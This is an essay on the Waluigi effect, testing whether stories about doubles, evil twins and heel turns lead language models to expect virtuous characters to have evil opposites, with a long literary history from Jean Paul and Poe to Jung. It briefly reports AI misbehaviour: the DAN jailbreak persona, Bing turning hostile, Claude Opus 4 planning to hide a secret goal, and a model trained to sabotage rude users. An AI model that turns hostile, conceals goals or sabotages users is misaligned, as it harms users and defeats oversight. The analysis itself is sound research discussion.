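# Doppelgängers, evil twins and hero–villain pairs as expectations that language models learn from stories

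## The claim that stories teach language models to expect an opposite character

The Waluigi effect is the claim that training a language model towards a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Writers on AI safety named it in February 2023 after Waluigi, the scheming counterpart of the hero Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. One explanation they gave is that stories often set a villain against a hero, turn a good character bad, or reveal a kindly character to be a fraud, so a model trained on many stories may learn that any virtuous character is likely to have an evil opposite. On this view, describing a chatbot's character as helpful and harmless also calls up the opposite character.

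### How a language model predicts text

A language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, with most of the probability on "Paris". To produce a longer passage, the software picks one fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. In a stage called pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous collection of books, web pages, forum threads and computer code, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a slightly higher probability to the fragment that actually came next. The result is a base model, which only continues the text it receives.

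Predicting text well takes more than knowing grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, that a program cannot reliably continue a worked multiplication such as 347 × 28 without something equivalent to the method of multiplying. The essay also includes a short story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, completed from its opening. In it, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, but he secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model similarly has to keep track of what Linda knows, what David wants, and what the author would probably do with them.

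A language model "expects" something of a character only in the sense that it gives it some probability. Let *s* be the text so far and P(*c* | *s*) the probability that the model gives to a continuation *c*. The model's expectation of an event is the sum of P(*c* | *s*) over all continuations in which the event happens. There are too many continuations to list, but a researcher can estimate the sum by running the model a thousand times on the same opening and counting the runs in which the event happens. If a kindly vicar turns out to be the murderer in 200 of those runs, the model's expectation of a guilty vicar is about 20%. A narrative prior is an expectation of this kind about a plot or character that the text has not yet settled.

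To turn a language model into a chatbot, developers lay the text out as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and have the model continue it from the Assistant's next turn. Marks and colleagues recount that Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question. Developers now also train the model further on such conversations, which they call post-training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score the model's replies, a second program learns to predict their scores, and the developers adjust the model until its replies score well.

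Marks and colleagues argue that even after all this, a chatbot's replies are mostly the lines the model predicts for a character. They compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story, though they are unsure how complete this account is. The argument from fiction depends heavily on the account, because if the Assistant were nothing like a character in a text, what usually happens to such characters would not help predict what happens to the Assistant.

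### February and March 2023

In early 2023, people were sharing a prompt called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", which got OpenAI's ChatGPT to speak as a rebellious persona that ignored the company's rules. Around the same time, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, was turning rude and hostile to some users with little provocation. *Waluigi Effect (Artificial Intelligence)*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, reproduces the tweets in which the theory of that name took shape.

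Their main author was Janus, who posts as @repligate and whom the profile page *Janus* describes as a "pseudonymous alignment researcher". On 8 February Janus wrote that ChatGPT's restrictions naturally evoke an entity like DAN, and called this principle enantiodromia, the psychiatrist Carl Jung's term for the emergence, over time, of the unconscious opposite of a one-sided attitude. On 18 February Janus wrote more generally that when a psyche or a narrative is constricted to one-sided extremes, its dynamics will "often invoke an opposing shadow", especially if the restrictions are in the prompt, where the system can read them. Two days later the account @kartographien suggested that RLHF may create a "shadow" assistant with the opposite of the desired properties, and proposed the names "Waluigi Effect" and "Enantiodromia" for this. The account added that it was early days and nobody knew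 for sure.

Janus's tweet of 18 February joins "psyche" and "narrative" with a slash, and the theory has included claims about both ever since. Whether people repress traits that later break out is a separate question from how often heroes in novels meet or become villains. A language model learns from the novels whether or not Jung was right about repression.

Cleo Nardo (2023) set out the theory at length on 3 March in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published on the forum LessWrong. Nardo's definition, which follows one of the @kartographien tweets almost word for word, is that after developers train a model to satisfy a desirable property P, it becomes easier to get the chatbot to satisfy the exact opposite of P. One commenter disputed "easier" and found the framing bizarre, since OpenAI's training had plainly made it harder to get mean replies out of ChatGPT, which made the rare successes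 more remarkable. Another suggested testing the claim by comparing a model with RLHF to the same model without it, but the post contains no such comparison.

Nardo gives three explanations and regards them as forms of the same one. One is the argument from stories. Another is that rules mostly appear in texts where somebody breaks them. The third is that describing a good character in detail takes a lot of information, and flipping its traits to their opposites takes very little more.

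### The argument from stories

Nardo makes this argument under the heading "Structuralist narratology", the study of the structures that plots have in common. In this scheme, a plot is a sequence of small events and a trope is a recurring group of them. The antagonist is so common a trope that it is easier to list the plots without one. A reader who has met the protagonist can guess what the antagonist is like by inverting the protagonist's traits. GPT-4, which Nardo says with some exaggeration has read every book ever written, can make the same guess. Nardo concludes that specifying the hero always summons the villain too.

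Nardo illustrates the claim with the Disney film *101 Dalmatians*. Roger and Anita love dogs, show compassion, enjoy simple pleasures and want a family. Cruella De Vil, who arrives thirteen minutes in, hates dogs, is cruel, wants money and fur, and has no children. Nardo calls her the couple's complete inversion and says that once a viewer has met them, she is a natural and predictable continuation.

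The Cruella example is a good one, but it comes from a single film. It also supports a weaker claim than "invariably" suggests, namely that Cruella is more probable after the viewer has met Roger and Anita than she was before. Some of that rise must come from the genre, since, as Nardo remarks, nobody would expect her outside a Disney dog story. Finding out how much comes from inversion would require keeping the genre fixed, changing the couple's traits and seeing whether the villain's traits changed with them. A commenter on the post did something close to this by asking ChatGPT to retell a fairy tale with a new hero. Princess Aurora had faced a dragon. When the hero became "XP-708-DQ", ChatGPT made it a robot and sent aliens in spaceships against it, and when the hero became a giant chocolate milkshake, the enemy became a volcano whose heat melted everything it met. The antagonist changed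 to suit the hero, but it became a fitting danger rather than a moral opposite.

For the story argument to reach chatbots, four things have to be true. Nardo does not number them, but the post relies on each:

1. Fiction often gives a virtuous character an evil opposite, in one form or another.
2. Language models learn this regularity from the fiction in their training data.
3. A description of a virtuous assistant sets the regularity off.
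4. The chatbot then behaves accordingly towards its users.

Premise 1 has to be tested through literary history and counts of plots, because no experiment on a language model can settle it. It is easy to confuse with a related observation by Marks and colleagues, that many AIs in fiction, such as the Terminator, are bad role models, and that AI assistants early in post-training sometimes express a wish to take over the world. A chatbot that took after the Terminator would simply be imitating a villain, which would not support the idea that virtue in a character brings on its opposite.

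The evidence on premise 2 comes mostly from tests in which models continue, judge or write stories, but some comes from inside the models. Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues summarise, found an internal feature, a recurring pattern of activity, in OpenAI's GPT-4o and named it the "toxic persona". It activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, and amplifying or suppressing it makes the model misbehave more or less often. The model therefore has a reusable representation of the villainous type, but the finding doesn't show whether that type becomes more probable once a hero has appeared.

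Premise 3 is the least examined of the four, though Nardo does propose a mechanism for it. People often improve a model's answers by describing the answerer in flattering terms, for example as Alice, a smart, honest, helpful, harmless assistant who never repeats common misconceptions. Nardo suggests that this works because characters described this way on the internet are more likely to give correct replies. More extreme flattery, such as describing Jane, who has an IQ of 9,000 and is perfectly honest and omnibenevolent, backfires because such text is almost certainly fiction, and in bad fiction the supposed genius makes mistakes whenever the plot requires them. If the mechanism is right, describing a saintly assistant could raise the probability that the text is a story, and so the probability of events typical of stories. Nardo reports no measurements for either Alice or Jane, as one commenter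 complained.

Other commenters doubted that a chat with an assistant is that kind of text. Post-training in effect adds a new genre, in which a user asks things and an AI system answers or declines, and the helpful party rarely turns out to be a traitor. In a relevant experiment, Marks and colleagues began the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4, another Anthropic model, with words about taking care not to reveal its secret goal, without specifying the goal. The model chose making paperclips, the stock goal of rogue AIs in stories about AI takeover, and planned how to hide it. It could evidently draw on fictional villains easily. But the experimenters had supplied the idea of a secret goal, and premise 3 requires the secret to follow from a description of virtue alone.

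Nardo's evidence for premise 4 was Bing, which turned from polite to hostile in the published transcripts and, according to Nardo, never turned back. Commenters replied that Bing eventually drifted back to ordinary replies, and that ChatGPT, after a user tricked it, returned to its usual manner at the next request. *Story Imprinting* (2026) provides more controlled evidence. After training on stories in which helpers sabotage people who insult them, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones, though the stories explicitly described the bad behaviour.

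### Someone else, a change of heart, or a mask

The word "opposite" in premise 1 covers three patterns, which differ in who is bad and when.

- A paired opposite is a second character whose traits invert those of the first. The hero stays good and someone else is bad.
- A heel turn, a term from professional wrestling, is a good character's change to bad. There is one character, who really was good until the change.
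- A concealed villain seems good and proves to have been bad from the start. Nothing in the character changes except what the reader knows.

In *101 Dalmatians*, Cruella De Vil is the paired opposite of Roger and Anita, who love dogs throughout the film and have no hidden wish to harm them. Someone who learned about stories from this film alone would expect a kind person to have a cruel enemy, and would have good reason to trust the kind person to the end.

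In a chat window the model writes only the Assistant's lines, so if it expects a paired opposite, that character has to be somebody else, perhaps the user or a person mentioned in the conversation. The pattern becomes dangerous when a user asks the chatbot to speak for a second character, as the DAN prompt did, because the model may then create that character by reversing the Assistant's virtues. That is a reason to worry about jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a chatbot's rules. Nardo's post raises the broader worry that the Assistant itself will go bad during a conversation, or has only been pretending to be good. For that, the model would have to expect a good character to turn bad or a villain to be hiding, and the Cruella example isn't evidence of either expectation.

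Marks and colleagues distinguish these cases more clearly than Nardo does. They ask whether a model might be simulating a whole story around the Assistant, and give two examples of how that could go wrong. In a story like *Breaking Bad*, the Assistant is truly helpful at first and then becomes corrupt, which is a heel turn. In a story like *The Manchurian Candidate*, the Assistant is a sleeper agent and does not know it. The sleeper comes closest to a concealed villain, but the story's author hides the truth from the character as well as the reader. Marks and colleagues note that the Assistant does not plan to go bad in either story, so a study of its goals and beliefs might find nothing wrong.

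Nardo's post does contain a concealed character, in the argument about broken rules. A prompt has Alice tell Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob agrees with suspicious zeal. Nardo reads this as the opening of a novel about a breakfast tyranny, in which Bob may be a secret croissant-lover deceiving the breakfast police. For the rest of the conversation the model's predictions are then a blend of two characters, the sincere Bob and the pretending Bob:

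P(next line | text) = P(sincere | text) × P(next line | sincere) + P(pretending | text) × P(next line | pretending)

Nardo conjectured that such a blend will typically end in the pretender, because a single pro-croissant line rules out the sincere Bob, whereas no anti-croissant line can rule out the pretender, who says such things too. Commenters quickly found the flaw, which is that each anti-croissant line still makes the pretender less likely. Suppose the sincere Bob always outputs A, the pretender outputs A or B with equal probability, and the two start out equally likely. Each A doubles the odds on sincerity, so after *n* of them the chance that B comes next is only 1 in 2(2ⁿ + 1). The chance of never seeing a B is the product of the chances of avoiding one at each line, and over an endless conversation that product falls towards 50%. The probability of ever seeing a B is therefore also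 50%, the same as the pretender's initial probability.

But a model can take in only a limited stretch of text, its context window. With a window of ten lines, the probability of the pretender can never fall below 1 in 1,025, so every line carries some risk of a B and a long enough conversation will eventually produce one. This minimum drops quickly as the window grows, to about one in a million at twenty lines. Nardo partly accepted the correction and wrote in the comments that the transitions "aren't inevitable".

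A heel turn is different because the character was not secretly bad all along, so good conduct need not make the turn any less likely. If every line carried the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a turn, the chance of at least one turn in a thousand lines would be about 63%, though in real plots turns presumably cluster where authors like to put them. If a chatbot has behaved well for a long time, it should be unlikely to be a concealed villain, but a heel turn might be as likely as ever, or even more likely. It therefore matters in practice which pattern a model has learned, and whether characters in fiction usually change from good to bad, as commenters thought, or from bad to good.

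### Recognising, predicting and writing a pattern

Premise 2 also bundles several things together, since a model can "learn" a pattern in three senses and may have one without the others.

Recognition is the easiest to test. A researcher gives the model a finished story and asks who the villain was, or whether anyone changed sides. The answer is in the text. For a famous film, it also appears many times in the training data, so a model that correctly labels Cruella De Vil as the villain may be repeating a plot summary.

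Prediction means reading the opening of a story by someone else, preferably an unfamiliar one, and assigning accurate probabilities to what follows. A model could correctly label every heel turn in a set of finished stories and still predict them badly, for example by expecting one after half of all openings when only one in twenty leads to one. Predicting heel turns takes the same concept as recognizing them, plus a sense of how common they are and what usually comes before them.

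When a model is simply asked for a story, the result depends on what it tends to write as well as what it can write, and the two can differ widely. Marks and colleagues note that base models can write high-quality code but often do not, because high-quality code is not always the most probable continuation. The same could hold for plots. Post-training could also affect them, because developers reward replies that human raters like, and a post-trained model may avoid in its own stories a betrayal that it would predict in someone else's. The commenter's milkshake and robot stories tested the writing of a post-trained model, so they are a poor guide to what a base model would predict halfway through a stranger's novel.

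The Waluigi argument depends mainly on prediction. If Marks and colleagues are right that a chatbot's replies are predicted lines for a character, then a chatbot that assigns a high probability to betrayal, given the conversation so far, is likely to betray. The ability to recognize betrayals in finished novels does not create this risk, and an assistant that writes a traitor into a story on request is only doing what the user asked.

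## Doppelgängers and evil twins in folklore and fiction

A double, or doppelgänger, is a character who duplicates another in looks, name or mind. It seems the most obvious of the devices that might lead a reader to expect an evil opposite. Many English speakers now use "doppelgänger" and "evil twin" almost interchangeably, but the older stories seldom divide the pair into a good and a bad character, and when they do, the bad one is sometimes the original.

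### Folk doubles

In Irish folklore, a fetch is the likeness of a living person that appears to a relative or friend. Francis Grose's *Provincial Glossary* of 1787 defines it as the "apparition of a person living". A fetch seen in the evening means that the person will soon die, but one seen in the morning means a long life. The brothers John and Michael Banim based their 1825 tale *The Fetches* on this belief. Catherine Crowe's collection of supernatural reports, *The Night-Side of Nature* (1848), helped make the German word *doppelgänger* familiar in English.

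A fetch foretells a death without causing it, and it is no more wicked than the person it resembles. Izaak Walton claimed in his biography of the poet John Donne that Donne, while in Paris in 1612, saw his wife walk twice through his room with a dead child in her arms on the night she gave birth to a stillborn daughter in England. Scholars have doubted the story, but the apparition in it shares the real woman's grief.

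Not all doubles are bad omens. The Norwegian vardøger performs a person's actions shortly before the person does. Goethe recalled in his autobiography that, after a painful parting from a woman he loved, he saw himself riding towards him in grey and gold clothes he had never worn. Eight years later he found himself on the same road in clothes like those, and he remembered the vision as calming. The folk double closest to an evil twin is the qareen of many Muslim societies, a spirit counterpart that may be kind or harmful. A malicious qareen tempts its person to behave badly, but the person need not be especially good to have one.

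### *Siebenkäs*: the double as friend

Writers used doubles for comedy long before they used them for horror. The Germanist Fleming (2004), in *Doppelgänger/Doppeltgänger*, starts with the Roman playwright Plautus. In Plautus's comedies, a lost twin or a disguised god takes a man's place, sleeps with his partner and confuses the whole town until the two meet. In some later plots, a kinder lookalike replaces a tyrant.

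Fleming links the change of mood to Descartes, who separated the mind from everything outside it, including a person's own body. Writers could then treat the body as a machine that moves about beside the self. In *Hesperus* (1795), by the German novelist Jean Paul, the hero Viktor remembers staring at his own body at bedtime until it seemed a stranger, and he later delivers a funeral speech over a wax figure of himself. The figure is neither good nor evil. Viktor is horrified by the thought that his body and his self have so little to do with each other.

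Jean Paul coined two similar words in his next novel, *Siebenkäs* (1796). *Doppeltgänger*, with a *t*, is his term for "people who see themselves". *Doppelgänger*, without it, is a joke about a wedding dinner so lavish that the second course arrives together with the first. Fleming observes that *Doppelgänger* later took over the meaning of *Doppeltgänger*.

Jean Paul invented the term for two close friends. Firmian Siebenkäs is a lawyer for the poor in a small German town, and Heinrich Leibgeber is a wandering satirist who cuts paper silhouettes for a living. They look the same except that Leibgeber limps and Siebenkäs once had a mole by his ear, which he has removed to improve the likeness. Each wanted the other's name, so they swapped. Both despise pettiness and enjoy laughing at the world, though Jean Paul mentions that Siebenkäs leans towards forgiving people and Leibgeber towards punishing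 them.

That contrast appears when Siebenkäs tries to collect his inheritance. His guardian, Blaise, uses the change of name as an excuse to withhold the money, and denies having written a letter promising that the change carried no risk. Siebenkäs squeezes Leibgeber's hand to keep him calm. Leibgeber pins Blaise in his chair, calls him a robber of orphans and cuts out his portrait so that he can invite strangers across half the world to hit it. Leibgeber is the fiercer of the two, but he is angry entirely on his friend's behalf.

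Without the inheritance, Siebenkäs and his wife, Lenette, fall into poverty and quarrel. Leibgeber rescues him by helping him fake his death, and they bury stones in place of a body. The trick deceives Lenette, so neither man is blameless. Still, the first character called a "doppelgänger" is a loyal friend who gives up his own name to save the hero.

### "William Wilson": the double as conscience

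Doubles soon became darker. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Devil's Elixirs* (1815), a monk commits two murders and learns that his double is about to be executed for them. He frees the double, who then murders the woman the monk loves. Both men are murderers, so the novel doesn't pair a good man with an evil copy.

In Edgar Allan Poe's 1839 tale *William Wilson* (1978, edited by T. O. Mabbott), the double is the virtuous one. The narrator is a spoiled boy who dominates every pupil at his English school except one, who has the same name, build and, as he later learns, birthday. This other Wilson, who cannot speak above a whisper, copies his clothes and walk and keeps offering him quiet advice. The narrator detests the advice, but later concedes that it never encouraged any of the follies of youth and that his rival's moral sense was far keener than his own.

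In Poe's "William Wilson", the narrator becomes a card cheat at Oxford while his friends think him frank and generous. He has just ruined a young nobleman when a cloaked stranger bursts in, whispers to the company to search the lining of the narrator's left sleeve, and vanishes. The narrator flees across Europe and the double follows, appearing only to stop plans that would have done serious harm. At a masked ball in Rome, the narrator is looking for another man's young wife when he feels a hand on his shoulder. He drags the double into a side room and stabs him with his sword. The dying man, who has the narrator's own face, tells him that he has murdered himself. Losing the double makes the narrator worse, and he passes at once from fairly trivial wickedness to monstrous crime.

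Throughout the story, the narrator calls his double a "villain" and "my arch-enemy and evil genius". A reader who believed him would get the roles backwards, and a language model could make the same mistake if it learned who is bad in a story mainly from who gets called bad.

Mabbott's notes to Poe's "William Wilson" show that the double could easily have been the villain. Poe took the plot from Washington Irving's sketch of a play that Lord Byron had planned, in which a masked stranger keeps following a reckless Spanish nobleman. Irving called the stranger a personification of conscience "or of the passions", which leaves open whether he is better or worse than the nobleman. For the card game, Poe used an earlier American tale in which a gentleman's friends drive him away because they mistake him for his identical twin, a scoundrel who cheated them. Poe kept the cheating but made the narrator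 the cheat and the double the one who exposes him.

### *The Double* and *Jekyll and Hyde*

Fyodor Dostoevsky's *The Double* (1846) is harder to classify. Its hero, Golyadkin, is a minor official in St Petersburg who goes uninvited to a birthday party for his office manager's daughter and is thrown out. On the way home through a snowstorm, he meets a man who looks exactly like him and who soon starts working at his office. At first the double is humble and grateful for Golyadkin's hospitality. Then he takes credit for Golyadkin's work, charms their superiors and leaves Golyadkin to pay for pies that the double ate. In the end Golyadkin sees copies of himself everywhere, and his doctor takes him to an asylum.

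The double behaves like a scoundrel, but Golyadkin is not virtuous either. He is vain and suspicious, and he longs to be accepted by people who find him ridiculous. The double has the ease in company that Golyadkin would like to have at the office, and few of the scruples that Golyadkin likes to think he has. According to *The Double*, a commentary on NYU's medical humanities site, both of them behave worse as things look worse for Golyadkin. Many readers think that Golyadkin is hallucinating, in which case some of the double's bad conduct may be Golyadkin's own.

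Robert Louis Stevenson's *Strange Case of Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (1886) comes closest to the pattern that the Waluigi argument depends on. Henry Jekyll is a respected London doctor who has hidden his less respectable pleasures since his youth. He invents a drug that turns him into Edward Hyde, a smaller and younger man who tramples a child and later beats an elderly member of parliament to death. In his written confession, Jekyll calls Hyde the only purely evil human being.

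In Stevenson's *Strange Case of Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, the drug turns Jekyll into the wholly evil Hyde but does not produce a purely good counterpart. When Jekyll changes back, he is "the old Henry Jekyll", the same mixture of good and evil that he believes everyone to be. Jekyll says the drug was neither diabolical nor divine, and that he might have released an angel if he had taken it in a nobler spirit. He attributes Hyde's evil to his own desires at the time, which his respectable surface had concealed.

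Two episodes in Jekyll's story suggest that suppressing a trait strengthens its opposite. Jekyll gives up the drug for two months, and when he relapses, Hyde is far more violent than before and commits the murder: "My devil had been long caged, he came out roaring." After a later period of good works, Jekyll is sitting in Regent's Park, comparing himself favourably with his neighbours, when he turns into Hyde without the drug. Carl Jung later built a psychological theory around such reversals. But Jekyll had been taking the drug for a long time and had never given up the wishes it served. A reader may reasonably learn from him to distrust a respectable man with a secret, but not to expect a sincerely good man to produce a monster.

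### What is the double for?

Otto Rank, a psychoanalyst in Sigmund Freud's circle, published the first psychoanalytic study of the double, "Der Doppelgänger", in the journal *Imago* (1914). He began with a new German film, *The Student of Prague*, in which a sorcerer takes a student's reflection out of the mirror and it goes off on its own. An old count begs the student, a superb swordsman named Balduin, to spare his only heir in a duel, and Balduin reluctantly promises to do so. On his way to the duel, Balduin meets his double, who has already killed the heir and is wiping his bloody blade.

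According to Rank, people originally imagined a second self, as a soul, a shadow or a reflection, because they loved themselves too much to accept that they would die. Once they no longer quite believed that it protected them, it became a reminder of death. Rank attributes the double's wickedness to guilt, since a hero who cannot admit to a wish hands it over to another self, who carries it out. Balduin's double fits this closely, because he does what Balduin had been about to do before giving his word.

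In "The Uncanny" (1919) Freud adopted Rank's account of the double as a comforting figure that becomes frightening, which fit his wider theory that uncanny things are familiar things the mind has repressed. He gave an example from a train journey, when a door swung open and he took a strong dislike to an elderly gentleman who turned out to be his own reflection. Freud added that the double can also represent conscience, the part of the mind that watches and criticises the rest, and futures that a person once hoped for but never had.

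These additions let the theory cover "William Wilson" and *The Double*. But a double made from disowned wishes should be worse than the hero, like Balduin's, while one made from conscience should be better, like Wilson's. Since the theory allows both, it cannot help a reader halfway through a story guess whether the hero or the double will be wicked.

The German media theorist Kittler (1985), in *Romantik Psychoanalyse Film*, attacked the theory on different grounds. When Rank calls the double "the phantom of our own ego", he is quoting Clara, a character in Hoffmann's story "The Sandman". Psychoanalysis thus claims to explain Romantic fiction scientifically while borrowing its explanation from a character in that fiction. Kittler argues that psychoanalysis therefore leaves two assumptions unexamined, one from the literary period that produced the double and one from the philosophy of the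 time, which split the human being into an object in the world and a self that knows the world.

The objection is strong against Rank's claim to have found something permanent in the mind. It is weaker as a history of doubles in general, because fetches and Plautus's twins did not come from German philosophy. It does fit the inward, haunting kind of double, and it is consistent with Fleming's view that this kind depended on a particular idea of the self.

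### The evil twin

An evil twin is a double who is the moral opposite of the original. Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) has an early example, in which an inventor gives his robot the face of Maria, a saintly woman who comforts the city's workers. The false Maria dances in a nightclub and spreads chaos, and the plot depends on people mistaking one for the other.

American television made the evil twin a cliché. In the *Star Trek* episode "Mirror, Mirror" (1967), a transporter accident sends Captain Kirk and three of his officers to a parallel universe where their peaceful Federation is a brutal empire and officers win promotion by assassination. Their savage counterparts take their place on the real *Enterprise*. The inversion is incomplete, though. The other universe's Mr Spock, whose goatee has become the standard joke about evil twins, is still logical and fairly honourable, and Kirk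 urges him to reform the empire.

In the episode, Spock locks up the savage visitors almost at once, and later remarks that civilised men can act like barbarians more easily than barbarians can act like civilised men. Cleo Nardo assumed the opposite, that a villain can imitate the hero's lines indefinitely, in arguing that a chatbot will drift towards a hidden villain.

Soap operas often feature impostors who go undetected for a while. In *Days of Our Lives* in the 1970s, Samantha Evans had her twin sister Marlena, a psychiatrist, locked in a mental institution and took her place. To the neighbours, someone they trusted seems to have suddenly changed for the worse, though the good sister has not changed. *All My Children* instead made the newcomer the good twin, giving the ruthless tycoon Adam Chandler a gentle brother, Stuart.

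Comic characters also show that an inverted copy need not be evil. Bizarro first appeared in a *Superboy* comic in 1958 as a faulty copy made by a duplicating ray. He looks monstrous and causes destruction, but he befriends a blind girl and mostly wants company. Later stories give him a cube-shaped planet whose people vow to do the opposite of everything done on Earth, so they prize ugliness and botched work. Bizarro reverses sense and competence, but he usually means well. In the Disney cartoon *Donald's Double Trouble* (1946), Donald Duck is rude and bad-tempered, so his opposite is a lookalike with perfect manners.

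### Waluigi himself

Nintendo's Waluigi, who has a sinister reputation among AI researchers, began as a doubles partner in a tennis game. Camelot, the studio that developed *Mario Tennis* (2000), needed a partner for Wario, the greedy counterpart of Mario whom Nintendo had introduced in 1992, so its designer Fumihide Aoki created Waluigi.

Waluigi's design partly inverts Luigi's. His cap carries an upside-down L, as Wario's carries an upside-down M. His name joins *warui*, the Japanese word for "bad", to Luigi's, and its syllables can be rearranged into *ijiwaru*, meaning spiteful. His character does not reverse Luigi's. Luigi is kind, modest and easily frightened, so a true opposite would be cruel, boastful and fearless. Waluigi is a schemer who cheats at sports and feels sorry for himself, and Charles Martinet, who voiced him for many years, treated self-pity as central to the part. He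 resents Luigi and appears alongside him in tennis, kart racing and party games, while Bowser is usually the villain of the main adventure games. Waluigi is a rival to Luigi, and he gave the Waluigi effect a memorable name without being a good example of it.

### What a model would expect

Let *v* be an opening that introduces a virtuous character, *D* the event that a double of that character appears, and *E* the event that an evil double appears. Then

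P(*E* | *v*) = P(*D* | *v*) × P(*E* | *D*, *v*)

A model that had learned only evil-twin stories would put the probability that a double is evil near 1. A model that had learned the whole tradition would allow for the double being a friend like Leibgeber, an accuser like the second Wilson, a more successful rival, an omen of death, or a villain like Hyde. As an invented example, suppose a double appears in 2% of stories with a given opening. The chance of an evil double is then 1.9% if 95% of doubles are evil, and 0.6% if 30% are.

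Nardo's argument also requires virtue to make a double more likely, and the literary tradition gives little reason to think it does. Hoffmann's monk is a murderer, Wilson is a cheat, and Jekyll has a secret life. Golyadkin has done less wrong, but he isn't especially virtuous. In these books doubles come to people who are guilty or divided, so a model that had learned from them should predict doubles more from signs of concealment than from goodness. Heroes get evil twins more often on television, but that may be because long-running series need new plots for their leading characters, who are usually good. To separate the effect of virtue from the effect of being the lead, a researcher would have to compare virtuous leads with disreputable ones in the same kind of series.

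Four famous books and a handful of screen examples also cannot establish how often each kind of double occurs in the text that models learn from. The evil twin may well be the most common, since people write so many summaries, jokes and fan fiction stories about *Star Trek*. But a model trained on both Poe and the fan fiction can use the wording and setting of the current text to predict which kind of double will appear. An accusing double should be more probable after a confession by a Gothic narrator with a bad conscience, and a double with a goatee after a transporter accident. By the same reasoning, a user who asks a chatbot to speak as its "evil twin" has already chosen the moral inversion, so the reply would reveal very little about whether that inversion was probable without the request.

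## Jung's enantiodromia and the shadow

The doubles in folklore and fiction usually have, or appear to have, a body separate from the hero's. Carl Jung described an opposite that forms inside one person and later takes over. He called this change enantiodromia, a term Janus has since applied to ChatGPT.

In *Psychological Types* (1921), Jung defined enantiodromia as the emergence of the unconscious opposite over time. He wrote that this reversal occurs "almost universally" ("practically always" in a later English translation) when an extreme, one-sided tendency dominates a person's conscious life. An equally strong opposing attitude builds up in the unconscious, then inhibits what the person consciously does, and finally breaks through conscious control.

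The build-up follows from Jung's wider theory of compensation, set out in the same book. Consciousness has to select, and whatever it excludes sinks into the unconscious and acts as a counterweight, which grows heavier as the conscious attitude becomes more one-sided. The person can overcome the resulting tension for a time with more effort, but eventually the excluded material returns in dreams and spontaneous images. Jung thought this material usually just supplements the conscious attitude, as when a dream supplies something the dreamer has overlooked, and opposes it outright only in extreme cases.

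Jung's examples of enantiodromia include Saul of Tarsus, who persecuted Christians before he became the apostle Paul, and Ramon Llull, a medieval soldier notorious for debauchery who became a missionary. He also cites Emanuel Swedenborg, who went from scholar to visionary, and Friedrich Nietzsche, who went from worshipping Richard Wagner to hating him. Nobody on his list is a good person who becomes wicked, and from a Christian point of view Saul and Llull became good. A model that learned the pattern from these cases would have more reason to expect a villain to reform than a hero to turn evil.

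### What Heraclitus wrote

Jung credited the idea to Heraclitus, a Greek philosopher who lived in Ephesus around 500 BCE and whose one book survives only in just over a hundred fragments. In Jung's paraphrase, Heraclitus discovered that sooner or later everything runs into its opposite. The word "enantiodromia" seems to come from a later ancient summary of Heraclitus's views.

Some of Heraclitus's fragments do describe opposites replacing each other. Cold things warm up, hot things cool, wet things dry out and dry things become wet. Another fragment describes living and dead, waking and sleeping, and young and old as the same thing in us, because each changes into the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heraclitus*, this does not make the opposites identical, since a person could not fall asleep if sleeping and waking were one state. The Internet Encyclopedia of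 Philosophy's *Heraclitus (fl. c. 500 B.C.E.)* uses the term "transformational equivalence" for the same reading.

Other fragments involve no reversal. Sea water is at once the purest and the most polluted water, because fish can drink it and people cannot. A river stays the same river because its water keeps changing. Neels (2019) lists four ways scholars have tried to bring all these pairs under a single thesis, and only one involves opposites turning into each other.

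Even the fragments about change lack most of what Jung needed. A cold thing warms up whether or not it was extremely cold, and nothing hidden has to build up first. Jung himself added the condition of one-sidedness and the unconscious counterweight. The one saying that Jung presents as a psychological application is a jibe, in which Heraclitus wishes his fellow citizens lasting wealth lest their depravity come to light. It refers to vice that already exists and stays hidden, which is closer to a concealed villain than to a change of character.

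### The shadow

Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* opens with a line from Jung about the shadow, the part of the personality that a person does not acknowledge. Jung says that everyone carries a shadow, and the less of it there is in the person's conscious life, "the blacker and denser it is". The line comes from lectures he gave in English at Yale in 1937. According to the editors of his *Psychology and Religion*, Yale published the lectures in 1938, Jung added to the German translation of 1940, and the standard English text combines the two.

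In the lecture, the line follows a remark that people are less good than they imagine or want to be. Jung then explains why an unacknowledged failing gets worse. A person who knows about a failing can correct it, and contact with the person's other interests keeps modifying it. A repressed failing never gets corrected, and it may burst out in an unguarded moment. In *Psychological Types*, by contrast, the excluded material is a counterweight that grows stronger because the conscious attitude pushes against it.

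The shadow is also less sinister than Nardo's use of the line suggests. Perlego's study guide quotes Jung's shortest definition, "the thing a person has no wish to be", and gives laziness, anger and jealousy as examples. In the Yale lectures, Jung calls the shadow inferior, primitive and awkward, but "not wholly bad", and says its childish qualities would enliven people's lives if convention allowed. By that description, the shadow of a polite and careful chatbot might be clumsy or silly without wanting to harm anyone.

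Jung thought that suppression provokes revolt. One of his patients dreamt of a military party that wanted to strangle the political left completely. When somebody objected that the left was already weak, the party answered that this was exactly why it should be strangled. Jung took the dream as a picture of how the patient treated the inferior part of himself. He thought this method plainly wrong, and told his audience that suppressing the shadow is no more a remedy than beheading is for a headache.

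### What repression would mean in a language model

A chatbot would go through the process Jung describes only if its training suppressed an unwanted trait without removing it, and the suppression itself made the trait stronger.

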